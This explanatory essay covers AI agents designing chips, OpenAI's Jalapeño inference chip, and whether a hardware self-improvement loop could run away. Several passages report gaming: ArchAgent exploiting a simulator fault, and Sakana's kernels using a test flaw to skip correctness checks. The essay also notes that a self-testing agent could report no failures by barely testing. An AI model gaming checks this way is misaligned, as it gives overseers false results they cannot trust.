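| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 59% | 47% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51% | 37% | 43% |
| GPT Codex-5.3 | 50% | 42% | 46% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47% | 34% | 22% |

Giving models tools often made their results worse, partly because some models crashed or failed to submit their work properly. Gemini recovered to 48%, the best agent score, with instructions to read every file, plan its changes, make them and then test them. Extra design tools barely improved the results. In most of the remaining failures, the agent finished normally but submitted a circuit that did the wrong thing. With basic tools, Gemini simulated its design in 27% of its correct runs but only 8% of its incorrect ones.

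The models in this test date from early 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since, so the scores probably understate what agents can do now. Flawed problems may also lower the scores. In *RTL-BenchMT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that existing RTL benchmarks include tasks whose description contradicts the test or leaves out essential details, so a model can follow the description exactly and still fail.

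*ChiProgramBench* (2026) tests newer models on a harder job. An agent sends signals to a circuit's pins, observes the outputs, and has to rebuild the circuit from what it learns. Hidden tests then check whether the copy works, and design tools compare its power, area and delay with those of the original.

The results differ widely from circuit to circuit. On one that computes dot products, a basic operation in neural networks, GPT-6 Astra passed all 138 tests in two of its four attempts and 133 in the other two. Claude Opus 5.5 never passed more than one test. Astra's two perfect copies also had 7–17% less area and 44% less delay than the original. Opus 5.5 did better on an Ethernet circuit, which handles network traffic, passing two cases in every run that Astra failed in every run.

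Astra still scored above 99% on the Ethernet circuit each time. In one run, its own 26 experiments found no mismatch, but the hidden tests showed that a required output signal never switched on. Programmers can fix a fault like that in released software, but a manufacturer may have to remake the chip.

Of the designs that passed every test, only three had a better combined score for power, area and delay than the original. About 90% used both more area and more power, although 41% were faster. Power and area largely determine the cost of a calculation on an AI chip, so a working circuit that uses more of both would often be worse than the original for that purpose.

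Agents also write the tests engineers use to look for faults. *AgentDV* (2026) describes a system that guides a model through this work. Claude could not set up a usable test environment without the system. With it, an average of 81% of Claude's tests passed across nine circuits, including 100% for a simple serial port and 55% for two encryption circuits.

A high pass rate can also mean that the tests are easy to pass. On another encryption circuit, 73% of the tests written by Alibaba's Qwen model passed, compared with 36% of Claude's, but Claude's tests covered more of the circuit. An agent that writes both a circuit and its tests could therefore report no failures because it tested very little. This is one reason Cui and colleagues had people supply the reference.

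### Whole processors from a short description

Some groups have had agents do all the design work from specification to layout. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave their agent a 219-word list of requirements. Twelve hours later it had produced several versions of a RISC-V processor, with layouts ready to send to a manufacturer. The design tools estimated a clock speed of 1.48 GHz, and the processor scored about the same on a standard test as a low-cost Intel Celeron from 2011.

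The layout measures 70 by 70 micrometres. A large AI chip covers around 800 square millimetres, enough for more than 150,000 such processors. Designing the large chip does not take 150,000 times as much work, because it repeats the same units many times, but its designers also have to make those units exchange data without delays.

*Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) acknowledges that the first version was weak at reasoning about architecture and timing and needed very precise instructions. Some people in the industry suspected that the underlying models had been trained on open-source RISC-V processors, which would have made the job easier. The second version took 80 hours to complete a less familiar design, an accelerator for TurboQuant, which is a recent method of compressing the working memory a language model uses while writing an answer.

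In two other projects, a person directed the work of AI agents. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), the person set the goals for each stage, proposed directions such as having the processor run instructions out of order, and decided when to stop. The agents wrote the code and checked it with 115 simulations and four runs on a real circuit board. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports that one person directing a group of agents took a small design from scratch to submission for manufacture in five weeks, working evenings and weekends. The design came with machine-checked proofs, and comparable proofs had taken expert teams years.

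These projects are good evidence that agents save labour. In companies, the savings can come from routine work. Igor Markov, the critic of AlphaChip, told Tom's Hardware (*AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*) that AI can turn an engineer's plain-language description of a chip's power wiring into a formal one in a couple of hours instead of a couple of days. But none of the small processors in these projects would make AI cheaper to run. To do that, an agent has to improve on designs that experts have already worked hard to optimise.

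### Beating expert designs in a simulator

ArchAgent, the AlphaEvolve-based system for processor design, has designed new replacement policies for one component, the cache (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026, *ArchAgent*). A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data, and its replacement policy decides what to discard when it fills up. Gemini models wrote the policies as code for a simulator, which measured how many instructions the processor completed per clock cycle.

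| Test | Gain over the best earlier policy | Search time |
|---|---|---|
| Google's multi-core workloads | 5.3% | 2 days |
| SPEC 2006, an older single-core benchmark that many researchers have studied | 0.9% | 18 days |

New policies in this field usually beat the previous best by 1–3%, and the margins have been shrinking. Gupta and colleagues estimate that ArchAgent made its gains three to five times faster than the people who developed the previous best policies. The larger gain came on the test that human designers had given less attention, so it may be due as much to that neglect as to ArchAgent's search.

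The search keeps whatever raises the score, so it also exploited a fault in the simulator that a human designer would have had little reason to look for. According to Cui and colleagues, the simulator failed to enforce a check, which allowed one early policy to drop some of the processor's memory traffic and make the processor look faster than any real one could be. The researchers later examined the final policies by hand to make sure that engineers could build them.

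In *ArchAgent v2*, Gonzalez, Gupta and colleagues (2026) moved on to prefetchers, circuits that guess which data the processor will need and fetch it early. A processor can have a prefetcher at each of three levels of cache, and a change that helps at one level may do harm at another. The team therefore improved the prefetchers one level at a time before optimising all three together. The software also rejected any design that used more memory than allowed.

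In two months, this search found a design that beat the winner of a 2026 championship by 0.3%. Its lead was larger on single cores with little memory bandwidth, where it ran 4.6% faster than the standard design, compared with 2.6% for the winner. Its gains on multi-core processors were small because simulating several cores is so slow that the search could include them only in its last stage.

The team analysed more than 12,000 candidates. Evaluating one could take 12 hours, and at that rate testing them one after another would take about 16 years. A large cluster of computers made the search possible, so more compute led directly to a better hardware design. But neither version of ArchAgent worked on an AI chip, and the simulator doesn't measure power or delay. Sagar Karandikar, one of the researchers, told Tom's Hardware that there was "still a lot of human guidance".

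### OpenAI's Jalapeño

Jalapeño is the strongest example of AI helping to design an AI chip that has been manufactured. OpenAI (2026) announced it in June as a joint project with the chip company Broadcom, and wrote that its models had sped up "parts of the design and optimization process". The chip is designed for inference (running trained models), not for training. Cheaper inference could still help AI research by lowering the cost of running AI agents and possibly freeing other chips for training.

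OpenAI gave more detail in August at Hot Chips, an industry conference. The figures below are from *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, published by Tom's Hardware.

| Component | Reported gain over the human baseline |
|---|---|
| Multiplier for 16-bit numbers (BF16) | 56% |
| Dot-product circuit for 4-bit numbers | 21% |
| Accumulator, which adds up results in 32 bits | 10% |
| Matrix unit | 10% less area |
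| SIMD unit, which applies one operation to many numbers at once | 8% less area |

All these figures come from OpenAI itself. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes the 56% as a gain in "PPA" (power, performance and area) but doesn't specify which of the three improved. OpenAI also hasn't published the human designs, so outsiders can't tell how good the baseline was. Google's comparison of AlphaChip with its engineers raised the same doubt.

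An improvement to one component improves the whole chip by less. Suppose the 56% is a saving in area and these multipliers cover 4% of the chip. The whole chip then needs only 2.2% less area. If the matrix units cover 30% of the chip, making them 10% smaller frees 3% of the chip, which is enough room for 11% more of them. If the chip spends half its running time on arithmetic and the other half waiting for memory, the extra units let it finish its work about 5% faster. These shares are invented, but real chips do spend much of their time moving data when they run a language model.

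OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the finished chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems at peak throughput on three public models. Savings of a few per cent in area can't explain most of that lead. OpenAI attributes it mainly to an architecture that keeps data close to the circuits that use it, and Tom's Hardware notes that people were responsible for the architecture.

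Shan, Xie and Nanos of the research firm SemiAnalysis examined the Jalapeño chip in OpenAI's laboratory and watched some of the benchmark runs, though OpenAI supplied all the numbers (*OpenAI Jalapeño*, 2026). The runs used single requests of a fixed length, which are easier to optimise for than the long exchanges of an AI agent. The analysts considered Nvidia's newer Rubin chip a fairer comparison because it uses the same generation of memory as Jalapeño. Using public Rubin results from July, they judged Jalapeño to be ahead in output per megawatt and about level in output per dollar.

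OpenAI also says that AI helped the team get from initial design to tape-out in nine months. But Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom built Jalapeno inference processor* points out that Broadcom reuses much of its circuitry from one customer's chip to the next, which saves time with or without AI. No one knows how long the team would have taken without OpenAI's models.

### Redwood and Ricursive Intelligence

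The startup Architect Labs says that two human architects wrote a high-level specification for its AI accelerator, Redwood, and that an AI system produced everything below that specification in under two weeks, including the RTL, the tests, formal proofs, and the software that controls the chip. It also says that when the architects changed the specification, the system could usually deliver a new, tested version within 48 hours. The company's announcement and paper appear in Chinese translation in 凤凰网's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款* (2026).

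Redwood runs at 250 MHz on an FPGA, the kind of reconfigurable chip that Thompson used for his evolved circuit, and has not been manufactured as its own chip. Architect Labs claims that it has 1.75 times the throughput of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and other devices, and uses about 47% less power. Buntz (2026), in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano*, explains that the Jetson figures are measurements, while the Redwood figures are projections for a chip made in a Samsung 8 nanometre process.

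The FPGA shows that the logic works well enough to run language models with billions of parameters. It can't show whether a manufactured Redwood would reach the projected speed and power, which depend on its physical layout. The company reports that its tests exercised at least 95% of each block and that no bugs appeared in the move from simulation to the FPGA. But according to its own paper, only 14% of chip projects get a working chip from their first attempt at manufacture.

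Architect Labs also reports that a Qwen model running on Redwood found improvements to Redwood's timing and kernels. That would be a small hardware loop, with a model improving the chip it runs on. The company doesn't say how large the improvements were, so the report helps little in estimating the loop's strength.

Ricursive Intelligence, Goldie and Mirhoseini's company, plans to build its business on the full hardware loop. Infobae reports that investors have put in $335 million and valued the company at $4 billion. Goldie expects demand for compute to grow at least 10,000-fold in five years. If price-performance doubled every two years, the same money would buy only about 6 times as much compute at the end of that period.

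AlphaChip arranges one block of a chip at a time. Ricursive says that its system optimises the whole chip at once and learns from each design, and Goldie has spoken of designing a chip in a week. Searching over the whole chip could find arrangements that engineers rule out when they divide it into blocks, but evaluating each one should take longer. The founders have described unusual wavy layouts and promised details later. Infobae found no production dates or new contracts with manufacturers. So far, most of the evidence for Ricursive's approach comes from AlphaChip, and that evidence is disputed.

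### Programming the chips that already exist

AI can also make existing chips do more by writing better kernels, which requires no new manufacturing. If an operator has 100,000 chips and new code makes them all 5% faster, the effect is like getting 5,000 extra chips as soon as the code passes its tests.

In a recent example, OpenAI's engineers started with kernels for the Jalapeño chip that were correct but slow, and an AI system rewrote them and measured the new versions on the chip. For selected parts of GPT-OSS, one of OpenAI's open models, the AI's kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those of human experts. OpenAI stresses that this speedup does not apply to the whole model. If those parts took up half of the model's running time, the whole model would run 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast.

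The time AI saves may matter as much as the speed of the code it writes. A new chip is little use until someone has written kernels for it, and each new family of models needs more. With AI's help, OpenAI's team got three open models running well on Jalapeño within two months, although none had been in the chip's original production plan. Shan and colleagues report that some of the kernels are about 3,000 lines long. OpenAI had no code of its own for the type of attention that DeepSeek's model uses, and its Codex system wrote the kernels without help from the company's kernel engineers. In under two weeks, throughput more than doubled at some settings. Gains that fast suggest that the first versions of the software were far from the chip's limits.

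Two properties of the hardware set those limits. If a chip can perform at most P operations per second and load B bytes per second from memory, and a kernel performs I operations on each byte it loads, the kernel's speed can't exceed

R = min(P, B × I).

ServeTheHome gives Jalapeño's peak as 13.4 × 10^15 operations per second and its memory bandwidth as 15.4 × 10^12 bytes per second. Memory bandwidth therefore limits any kernel that performs fewer than about 870 operations per byte. A kernel that performs 200 operations per byte can reach at most 3.1 × 10^15 operations per second, or 23% of the peak. If the existing version runs at 2 × 10^15, a perfect rewrite will make it only 1.54 times as fast.

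A better kernel can sometimes raise I by reusing data before discarding it, and researchers can change the model so that it needs fewer operations. Once a kernel is close to its limit, more work on the same operation and chip speeds it up very little. New chips and models give programmers more to optimise, but each new kernel also has a limit that only better hardware or a different method can raise.

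Claims of very large speed-ups therefore need careful checking. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced its AI CUDA Engineer, which wrote kernels for Nvidia's chips, and claimed that common operations ran 10 to 100 times faster. Outside programmers found that some of the kernels used a flaw in the test to avoid the check for correct results, and Sakana acknowledged the problem. ArchAgent's early policy failed in a similar way, but anyone with the right chip could run Sakana's kernels and discover the error quickly.

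Even a genuine speed-up depends on how slow the original code was. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) includes a task in which Claude has to make AI training code run faster. A model can make slow code many times faster, but experts have usually spent months improving the code for a frontier training run, so there is much less running time left to save.

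## Why has half a century of computer-aided chip design not led to runaway progress?

Language models are the latest of many programs that have taken over parts of chip design. For more than fifty years, engineers have used computers to design better computers, which then ran better design software. The result was decades of steady exponential growth, which took more and more research to sustain, and then a slowdown. Sceptics argue that if such loops tended to run away, this one should have, so AI is unlikely to cause a runaway either. In the best-known reply, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the loop was never closed, because the people designing the chips did not think any faster when the chips improved.

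### What software took over

Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. Engineers drew them by hand, and technicians cut the enlarged patterns out of plastic film. By 2013, according to Yudkowsky, the largest Core i7 processors had over two billion transistors. An engineer who could draw and check ten transistors a day would need about a year for the 4004 and 800,000 years for the Core i7.

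| Work | When software took over much of it | What changed for engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit simulation | 1970s | Programs such as SPICE calculated a circuit's voltages and currents, so engineers no longer had to build a trial version from separate parts |
| Layout | 1970s for drawing, 1980s for placement and routing | Engineers could copy repeated pieces on a screen, and later let a program place and wire thousands of standard cells |
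| Logic synthesis | Late 1980s onwards | Engineers described what a circuit should do in code, and a program chose the gates |
| Formal checking | 1980s in research, 1990s in industry | Programs could prove that a circuit had a stated property in every possible state |

Each step let an engineer work in larger units. One line of RTL code can add two 64-bit numbers, while even the simplest circuit for this needs about 300 gates. An engineer who writes the line doesn't have to think about the gates, and can describe a much larger chip in the same time.

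Formal checking became important because larger designs are harder to test. An adder with two 64-bit inputs has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, and a simulator that tried a billion pairs a second would need about 10^22 years to test them all. A formal tool analyzes all the pairs together. Missing a case can be expensive: in 1994, a fault in the Pentium's division circuit cost Intel $475 million. But a formal proof covers only the property that engineers wrote down, under the assumptions they made (Wang, 2026, *Between Spark and Silicon*).

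Since 2012, engineers have also used a language called Chisel to write programs that generate families of related circuits. Wang cites a team that used such generators and taped out eleven RISC-V chips in five years.

Nobody can say how much faster computer-aided tools have made chip design. Wang argues that a clear answer would require comparing similar chips, teams and standards of checking, and finds no public record that does this over the decades. In a 2024 industry survey, 75% of chip projects were behind schedule. One plausible reason is that companies used the time saved by better tools to design more complicated chips. But Wang warns against judging the tools by such surveys, because the mix of projects and the definition of success have also changed.

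### What each doubling cost

It took about twenty doublings and forty years to get from the 4004 to the Core i7, or roughly two years per doubling. The doublings did not come faster as the design software improved. Some of the trends behind Moore's law then broke down. The speed of single processors stopped keeping pace around 2004 because faster clocks produced too much heat, so designers put several processor cores on each chip instead. Transistors kept shrinking, but more slowly. Intel had planned to introduce its 10 nanometre process in 2016 but did not reach volume production until 2019.

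Even the steady period required more and more research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple equation:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers.

A doubling every two years is a continuous growth rate of about 35% a year. If that rate stays constant while the number of researchers rises, each researcher must be contributing less to it. To count researchers, the economists divided companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers. A company that spends $100 million on research when skilled workers earn $100,000 counts as having 1,000 researchers, even if half the money goes to equipment.

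On this measure, doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers today as in the early 1970s. There have been roughly 21 doublings since then, so each needed about 15% more research than the last, on average. If progress is proportional to research effort, as it is in the equation, the research force of the early 1970s would now need about 36 years to double chip density once.

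The 18-fold rise occurred even though better tools had made researchers more productive. If the tools had made each researcher five times as productive, for example, the underlying problems would have become 90 times as hard. The feedback from better computers could therefore have been real without visibly accelerating progress.

Research spending is a rough measure of effort, though. Chip companies also pay for work on power use, software and new kinds of product. If the share spent on density fell from 80% to 40%, the true rise in effort was ninefold rather than 18-fold. Equipment prices may also have risen faster than wages, and rival companies often pay to solve the same problem separately. Company spending also leaves out research at universities and government laboratories, which could bias the estimate in either direction. But the share spent on density would have had to fall 18-fold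 to explain the whole increase, which seems unlikely.

It is harder to know why the extra researchers achieved so little. The title of the economists' paper suggests that good ideas became scarcer. Yudkowsky suspects that in many fields of science, social factors dilute the average contribution about as fast as new researchers join. If this also happened in the chip industry, a small group of very fast researchers might avoid much of the decline. Yudkowsky also wonders whether Intel adjusted its research spending to match what the industry expected from Moore's law. If so, the steady two-year rhythm was partly a business decision, and is weaker evidence of how quickly the engineers could have gone.

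The same record can look much more encouraging, because the number of transistors on a leading chip doubled about twenty times while research effort doubled about four times. Later economic models use this ratio to estimate how strong the loop is. Yudkowsky quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's remark that Intel "does not employ 343 million people". It might have needed that many if its staff had to grow as fast as its chips improved.

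### Old tools and steady growth

The computer scientist Nick Szabo accepts that computers help to improve computers, and dates the process to the first compiler and the first circuit-design software. He accepts that the resulting growth can be exponential or faster for a while, but expects it always to flatten as it approaches physical limits. In his view, computers have taken over particular operations, such as arithmetic and typesetting, and rapid improvement in each has not produced rapid improvement in intelligence. He also argues that the accuracy of a simulator limits what automated search can reveal about the world, so he expects large gains where simulation is accurate and small ones elsewhere.

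Chip design fits much of this description. Each tool does one kind of work, and software succeeded first where engineers could calculate the result. However, Szabo's argument about physical limits doesn't show how soon growth must slow. Yudkowsky estimates that the brain uses about a million times as much energy per operation as physics requires at room temperature, which leaves a lot of room above human ability.

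The economist Robin Hanson made a broader argument in a 2008 blog debate, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He wrote that tools often help improve other tools, and that sometimes a group of them improves together especially quickly. He argued that these "storms of mutual improvement" usually end soon, and counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

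Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools did not make the team extraordinarily productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few important ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

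Engelbart's experience is good evidence against the idea that a small team with self-improving tools will soon overtake everyone else. It can't explain why the chip industry as a whole didn't see runaway progress, because the industry had the large community that Engelbart lacked. Yudkowsky's explanation in the debate covers both cases. He thought the important factor was how quickly a competitor's output becomes one of its inputs. Engelbart's mouse, for example, makes it easier to edit a document, but the user still has to decide what to write.

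### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky once asked Ray Kurzweil why his chart extended Moore's law past the point where computers would have a billion times the power of a human brain. Yudkowsky found it odd that such minds would still need the usual time to double the speed of computers. Kurzweil answered that machine superintelligence would be what kept the trend going, and seemed to suggest that the work might get harder as fast as the intelligence grew. Yudkowsky stresses that the answer was impromptu and that Kurzweil may have changed his mind since.

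Yudkowsky sees Moore's law as the result of engineers solving a series of problems, so faster engineers should produce a faster Moore's law. His simplest model makes computer speed, v, depend on s, the amount of thinking time that researchers have put in, with v = e^s. People's thinking time passes at the same rate as the calendar, so v = e^t, which is ordinary exponential growth. If the researchers run on the computers they design, their thinking time passes at the speed of those computers:

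ds/dt = e^s, and so v = 1/(c − t),

where c is a constant. This is Kurzweil's general growth rule with an exponent of 2, so each doubling takes half as long as the last, and speed becomes infinite at time c. If the first doubling takes 18 months, all of them fit into 36. Yudkowsky does not offer this as a forecast. He takes from it only that chip designers whose minds speed up with their chips should beat a trend set by designers whose minds do not.

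Fifty years of data on human engineers may be a poor guide to what happens when AI does the engineering. This is a version of the Lucas critique in economics. In the 1970s Robert Lucas pointed out that economists had observed a trade-off between inflation and unemployment while the US central bank was trying to hold inflation down. When the bank changed its policy, employers and workers changed their expectations, and the relationship shifted.

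Hanson prefers what psychologists call the outside view, which predicts an event from the record of similar ones. Experiments have shown that it works well for software projects and Christmas shopping. Yudkowsky objects that people choose different records to compare AI with. Kurzweil uses Moore's law, Hanson uses farming and industry, and others use failed prophecies of a new world. But Hanson fairly complains that nobody can directly measure the knowledge and difficulty in Yudkowsky's models, unlike the number of transistors on a chip, so it is easy to invent a model that gives the answer one wants.

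Yudkowsky's reply is that an AI choosing among investments should prefer the one that brings returns soonest, so his argument doesn't depend on chips improving quickly. A gain of 0.1% an hour compounds to a more than 6,000-fold increase over a year, far more than an investment that takes the whole year to produce a hundredfold gain. Yudkowsky therefore expected an AI to improve its software, and to rent or otherwise obtain existing computers, before waiting for new factories. The chip industry's record is weaker evidence about that path than about the hardware loop.

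### Was the loop already closed?

The commenter Tim Tyler repeatedly objected that chip engineers already use computers, so Moore's law is already recursive. Yudkowsky responded in his post *Sustained Strong Recursion* with a thought experiment about how changing the engineers' computing power would affect the rate of progress.

The strength of the feedback loop between computers and chip design depends on how much each improvement in computers helps designers. Intel's engineers could not finish a modern chip without computers, but making those computers twice as fast might make little difference. An engineer who spends 10% of her time waiting for software would get 5% of her time back. Faster computers would help substantially with some tasks, since the designers in Google's account of chip placement could wait 72 hours for an evaluation. But without productivity data, outsiders can't tell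 how typical that is.

Much of the progress also happened in manufacturing. In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, one reader argued that the moves from 65 to 45 and 32 nanometres needed computers that could simulate the new designs better. Another replied that the bottleneck was learning to make such small circuits work reliably, and that a company could then get a faster chip by reusing its old design. Both can be true, since engineers use simulation to plan a manufacturing process and then have to run the process to find out what goes wrong. But if the second reader is right, even perfect circuit-design software would have sped up Moore's law only a little.

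The estimate by Bloom and colleagues allows a rough test of whether rising difficulty would cancel the benefit of faster researchers. With researchers' speed doubling every generation of chips, the benefit would be fully canceled only if each doubling took twice as much research as the one before. Historically, it took about 15% more. At that rate, each generation would take about 58% as long as the last. A two-year doubling would be followed by one of 14 months and then one of 8, and the whole series would take less than five years.

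That result supports Yudkowsky's claim that diminishing returns of the historical size would not stop a fully closed loop, but it does not make a five-year runaway likely. The calculation treats all research spending as thinking, when much of it pays for equipment and trial production that faster minds cannot replace. Since 2004, chips have improved mostly by offering more parallel computing, which would make it easier to add AI researchers than to speed them up. Doubling a research team every generation would probably waste more effort than the chip industry's gradual expansion did. The 15% figure also comes from a period when transistors could still shrink a great deal, and the next doublings may be much harder.

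### How much automation would be enough?

By the standards of 1971, software already does nearly all the work of designing a chip. Suppose 2,000 engineers spent four years on the Core i7, a chip that would take 800,000 person-years to draw by hand. They would have put in 8,000 person-years, or 1% of that total, and software would have done the other 99%. Yet the engineers were still busy full-time, because they had moved on to architecture, checking and other work that software could not do. The share of an old job that software has taken over therefore shows very little about whether the speed of human work still limits progress.

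How much automation speeds up research depends on how much of the *current* work still needs people. If software instantly does a fraction a of that work, the same people can do 1/(1 − a) times as much research, which is ten times as much at 90% and a hundred times as much at 99%.

Even the tenfold gain would not by itself cause runaway progress. Suppose software suddenly took over 90% of the remaining research behind Moore's law, and the number of researchers stayed fixed. If each doubling continued to require 15% more research than the last, the next would take about 12 weeks instead of two years, and the one after it about 14 weeks. The first 16 doublings would take roughly 13 years, compared with 32 at the historical pace, and by then a doubling would again take about two years. Real factories could not introduce a new generation every 12 weeks, so the actual speedup would be smaller.

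Progress would accelerate further only if software kept taking over the work that people still do. With a fixed workforce, software would have to take over about 13% of that remaining work with each doubling just to hold Moore's law steady, on top of the help that tools have provided all along. If software took over work faster than that, each doubling would take less time for as long as the faster pace lasted. The precedent doesn't stop applying at any particular percentage of automation, because even 99% automation leaves a limit on the speed of progress if the last 1% always needs a person.

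This history would be a much weaker guide to the future if AI could also take on the new work that appears as designs grow. Earlier tools could not learn new tasks. Engineers who had a placement program still had to write another program to check division circuits, and they did the checking themselves until that program worked. A general AI system that could learn new tasks as they arose would remove the reason people stayed busy through fifty years of automation. Today's design agents can already move between several of these tasks, but not yet all of them.

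## How long does one turn of the loop take, and what holds it up?

Even an AI that could do every task in chip design would have to wait for factories to make the chips. OpenAI's Jalapeño chip should take about two and a half years from the hiring of its first designers to its first useful work, and design took a little over half of that. If AI had finished the design in a month, the whole cycle would have been about twice as fast. Any further speedup would have to come from manufacturing, memory, electric power and how quickly operators replace old chips.

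### From first idea to useful work

After tape-out, the manufacturer makes a set of masks, the plates that carry the circuit's pattern, and uses them to print the circuit onto silicon wafers one layer at a time. It cuts the wafers into chips and packages each one with its memory. Engineers then test the first chips, write software for them, and often send a corrected design back to the factory before operators install the chips in large numbers.

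| Stage | Usual time | Jalapeño |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and architecture | Several months | About 8 months |
| First RTL code to tape-out | 18–24 months | 9 months |
| Manufacture, packaging and factory tests | 3–4 months for the wafers, then 1–2 months | About 6 months |
| Laboratory tests, corrections and software | 6–12 months | 7 months, as planned |
| Installation in large numbers | Months if the building and its power supply are ready, years if not | Mostly in 2027 |

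The design time of 18–24 months comes from Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, who called it "the old baseline" in Tom's Hardware's *This is how AI should be used*. The other usual times are rough industry norms that vary a lot between projects.

*The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture and Chip Design* (Dean, 2019) gives a shorter time for the whole process, often 18 to 24 months to finish the design, make the chips and install them in a data centre. Google's first TPU, a much simpler chip than today's, took about 15 months from the start of design to its first use in data centres in 2015.

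### Jalapeño's calendar

Published figures for Jalapeño's development time differ mainly because they start from different events. OpenAI announced that it reached tape-out in nine months, but according to ServeTheHome, that count began with the first RTL code, after engineers had already chosen an architecture. Shan and colleagues counted about 16 months, starting from the first hiring in mid-2024. Both counts end at tape-out in November 2025.

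The calendar below takes June 2024 as the start, which makes the time to tape-out 17 months.

| Date | Event | Months from start |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | OpenAI begins to hire the team | 0 |
| Late 2024 | The team has an architecture concept | About 5 |
| February 2025 | Engineers write the first RTL (nine months before tape-out) | 8 |
| November 2025 | Tape-out | 17 |
| May 2026 | The first chips come back from the factory | 23 |
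| August 2026 | Three public models run on the chip, and a corrected version is in the factory | 26 |
| December 2026 | OpenAI's deadline for starting to use the chips | 30 |
| Late 2027 | The factory delivers most of the planned production | 40 or more |

Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026) supports this calendar. It gives less than 20 months from the first architecture to the first chip, and puts the chips' return in May. Two other dates fit less well. OpenAI's timeline at Hot Chips had Codex running in early 2026, before the chips came back, so that entry may refer to a simulation. In the Tom's Hardware interview, Ho dates the start of the AI-assisted design work to November 2025, which is probably a slip because the team taped out the chip that month.

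OpenAI had hoped to finish sooner. In September 2025 Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, reported that the chip's planned introduction had slipped from the second quarter of 2026 to the third at the earliest. By August 2026 OpenAI was promising to begin introducing the chip by the end of the year, and was still qualifying it for production and improving the chip's software.

The first version of the chip also needed a revision, which Shan and colleagues report does about 25% more work per watt. If the revision takes as long to manufacture as the first version did, a batch that entered the factory in August will return in February 2027. An AI that caught such problems before tape-out could save several months in manufacturing as well as in design.

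Jalapeño should take 22 months from first RTL to planned deployment, which is within Dean's norm from 2019. So AI has shortened one stage but has not yet made the whole process visibly faster. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because Jalapeño is more complicated than the chips of 2019 and its team had no earlier design to build on.

AI, Broadcom's reuse of existing circuitry and cautious engineering choices all helped keep the design to nine months. Ho told Tom's Hardware that the team had avoided difficult technologies such as 3D stacking. He said in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's Jalapeño ASICs are deployed alongside AMD EPYC 'Turin' CPUs as hosts* that the team also paired the chip with a mature AMD processor to reduce risk and save time. Ho won't promise nine months for the next chip, but he expects AI to keep making design faster than it would otherwise be.

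### What faster design can save

Amdahl's law gives the speedup of a whole process when only part of it gets faster. If a part that takes up a fraction p of the time becomes s times as fast, the whole process becomes

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about programs that only partly benefit from extra processors. It is the same limit that applied to the engineer whose coding tool could not help with the rest of her job.

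Jalapeño's design, including hiring, took 17 of the 30 months to planned deployment, so p = 17/30. If AI cut those 17 months to one, s would be 17 and the whole cycle would take 14 months instead of 30, making it about 2.1 times as fast.

| What AI speeds up | Length of the cycle | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 months | 1 |
| First RTL to tape-out, from 9 months to 1 | 22 months | 1.4 |
| All of design, from 17 months to 1 | 14 months | 2.1 |
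| All of design, to no time at all | 13 months | 2.3 |
| All of design to 1 month, and laboratory work and software from 7 months to 2 | 9 months | 3.3 |

AI has already sped up some of the work that follows manufacture. Infobae reports that in one test of attention on Jalapeño, OpenAI's models raised performance from 0.31% of the chip's theoretical limit to 88.94% in about 40 hours. Shan and colleagues add that OpenAI's simulator predicts the chip's performance to within 5%, so programmers can test ideas without waiting for the hardware. But to get a chip ready, engineers also have to find out whether thousands of chips will work reliably for years, and some faults appear only after long use.

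The speedup is smaller if the cycle ends when the chips are available in quantity. Measured to the end of 2027, the cycle lasts about 42 months, and cutting design to one month would make it 1.6 times as fast.

A company can introduce chips more often than once per cycle by working on several generations at once, but this doesn't shorten the time it takes for an improvement in AI to come back as better hardware. With a new design every year, chips would arrive every year even if each took 30 months. OpenAI's second chip was approaching tape-out before the first had entered service, and the third was in development. But the AI that helps design a chip can't have benefited from that chip or from others still on the way. OpenAI's engineers began work on Jalapeño with models such as o3, and the chips won't run AI in large numbers until 2027.

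### Wafers, packaging and memory

A wafer for an advanced chip goes through more than a thousand steps, most of which have to happen in order. Machines deposit a film, print a pattern on it, etch away the unwanted material, and repeat this for dozens of layers. Each wafer takes three or four months. Adding machines lets a factory process more wafers at once, but it doesn't make any one of them finish sooner.

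The finest layers of advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. It sold 44 of them in 2024, at prices that can exceed $200 million each. The factories that house them take years to build. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, started building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024.

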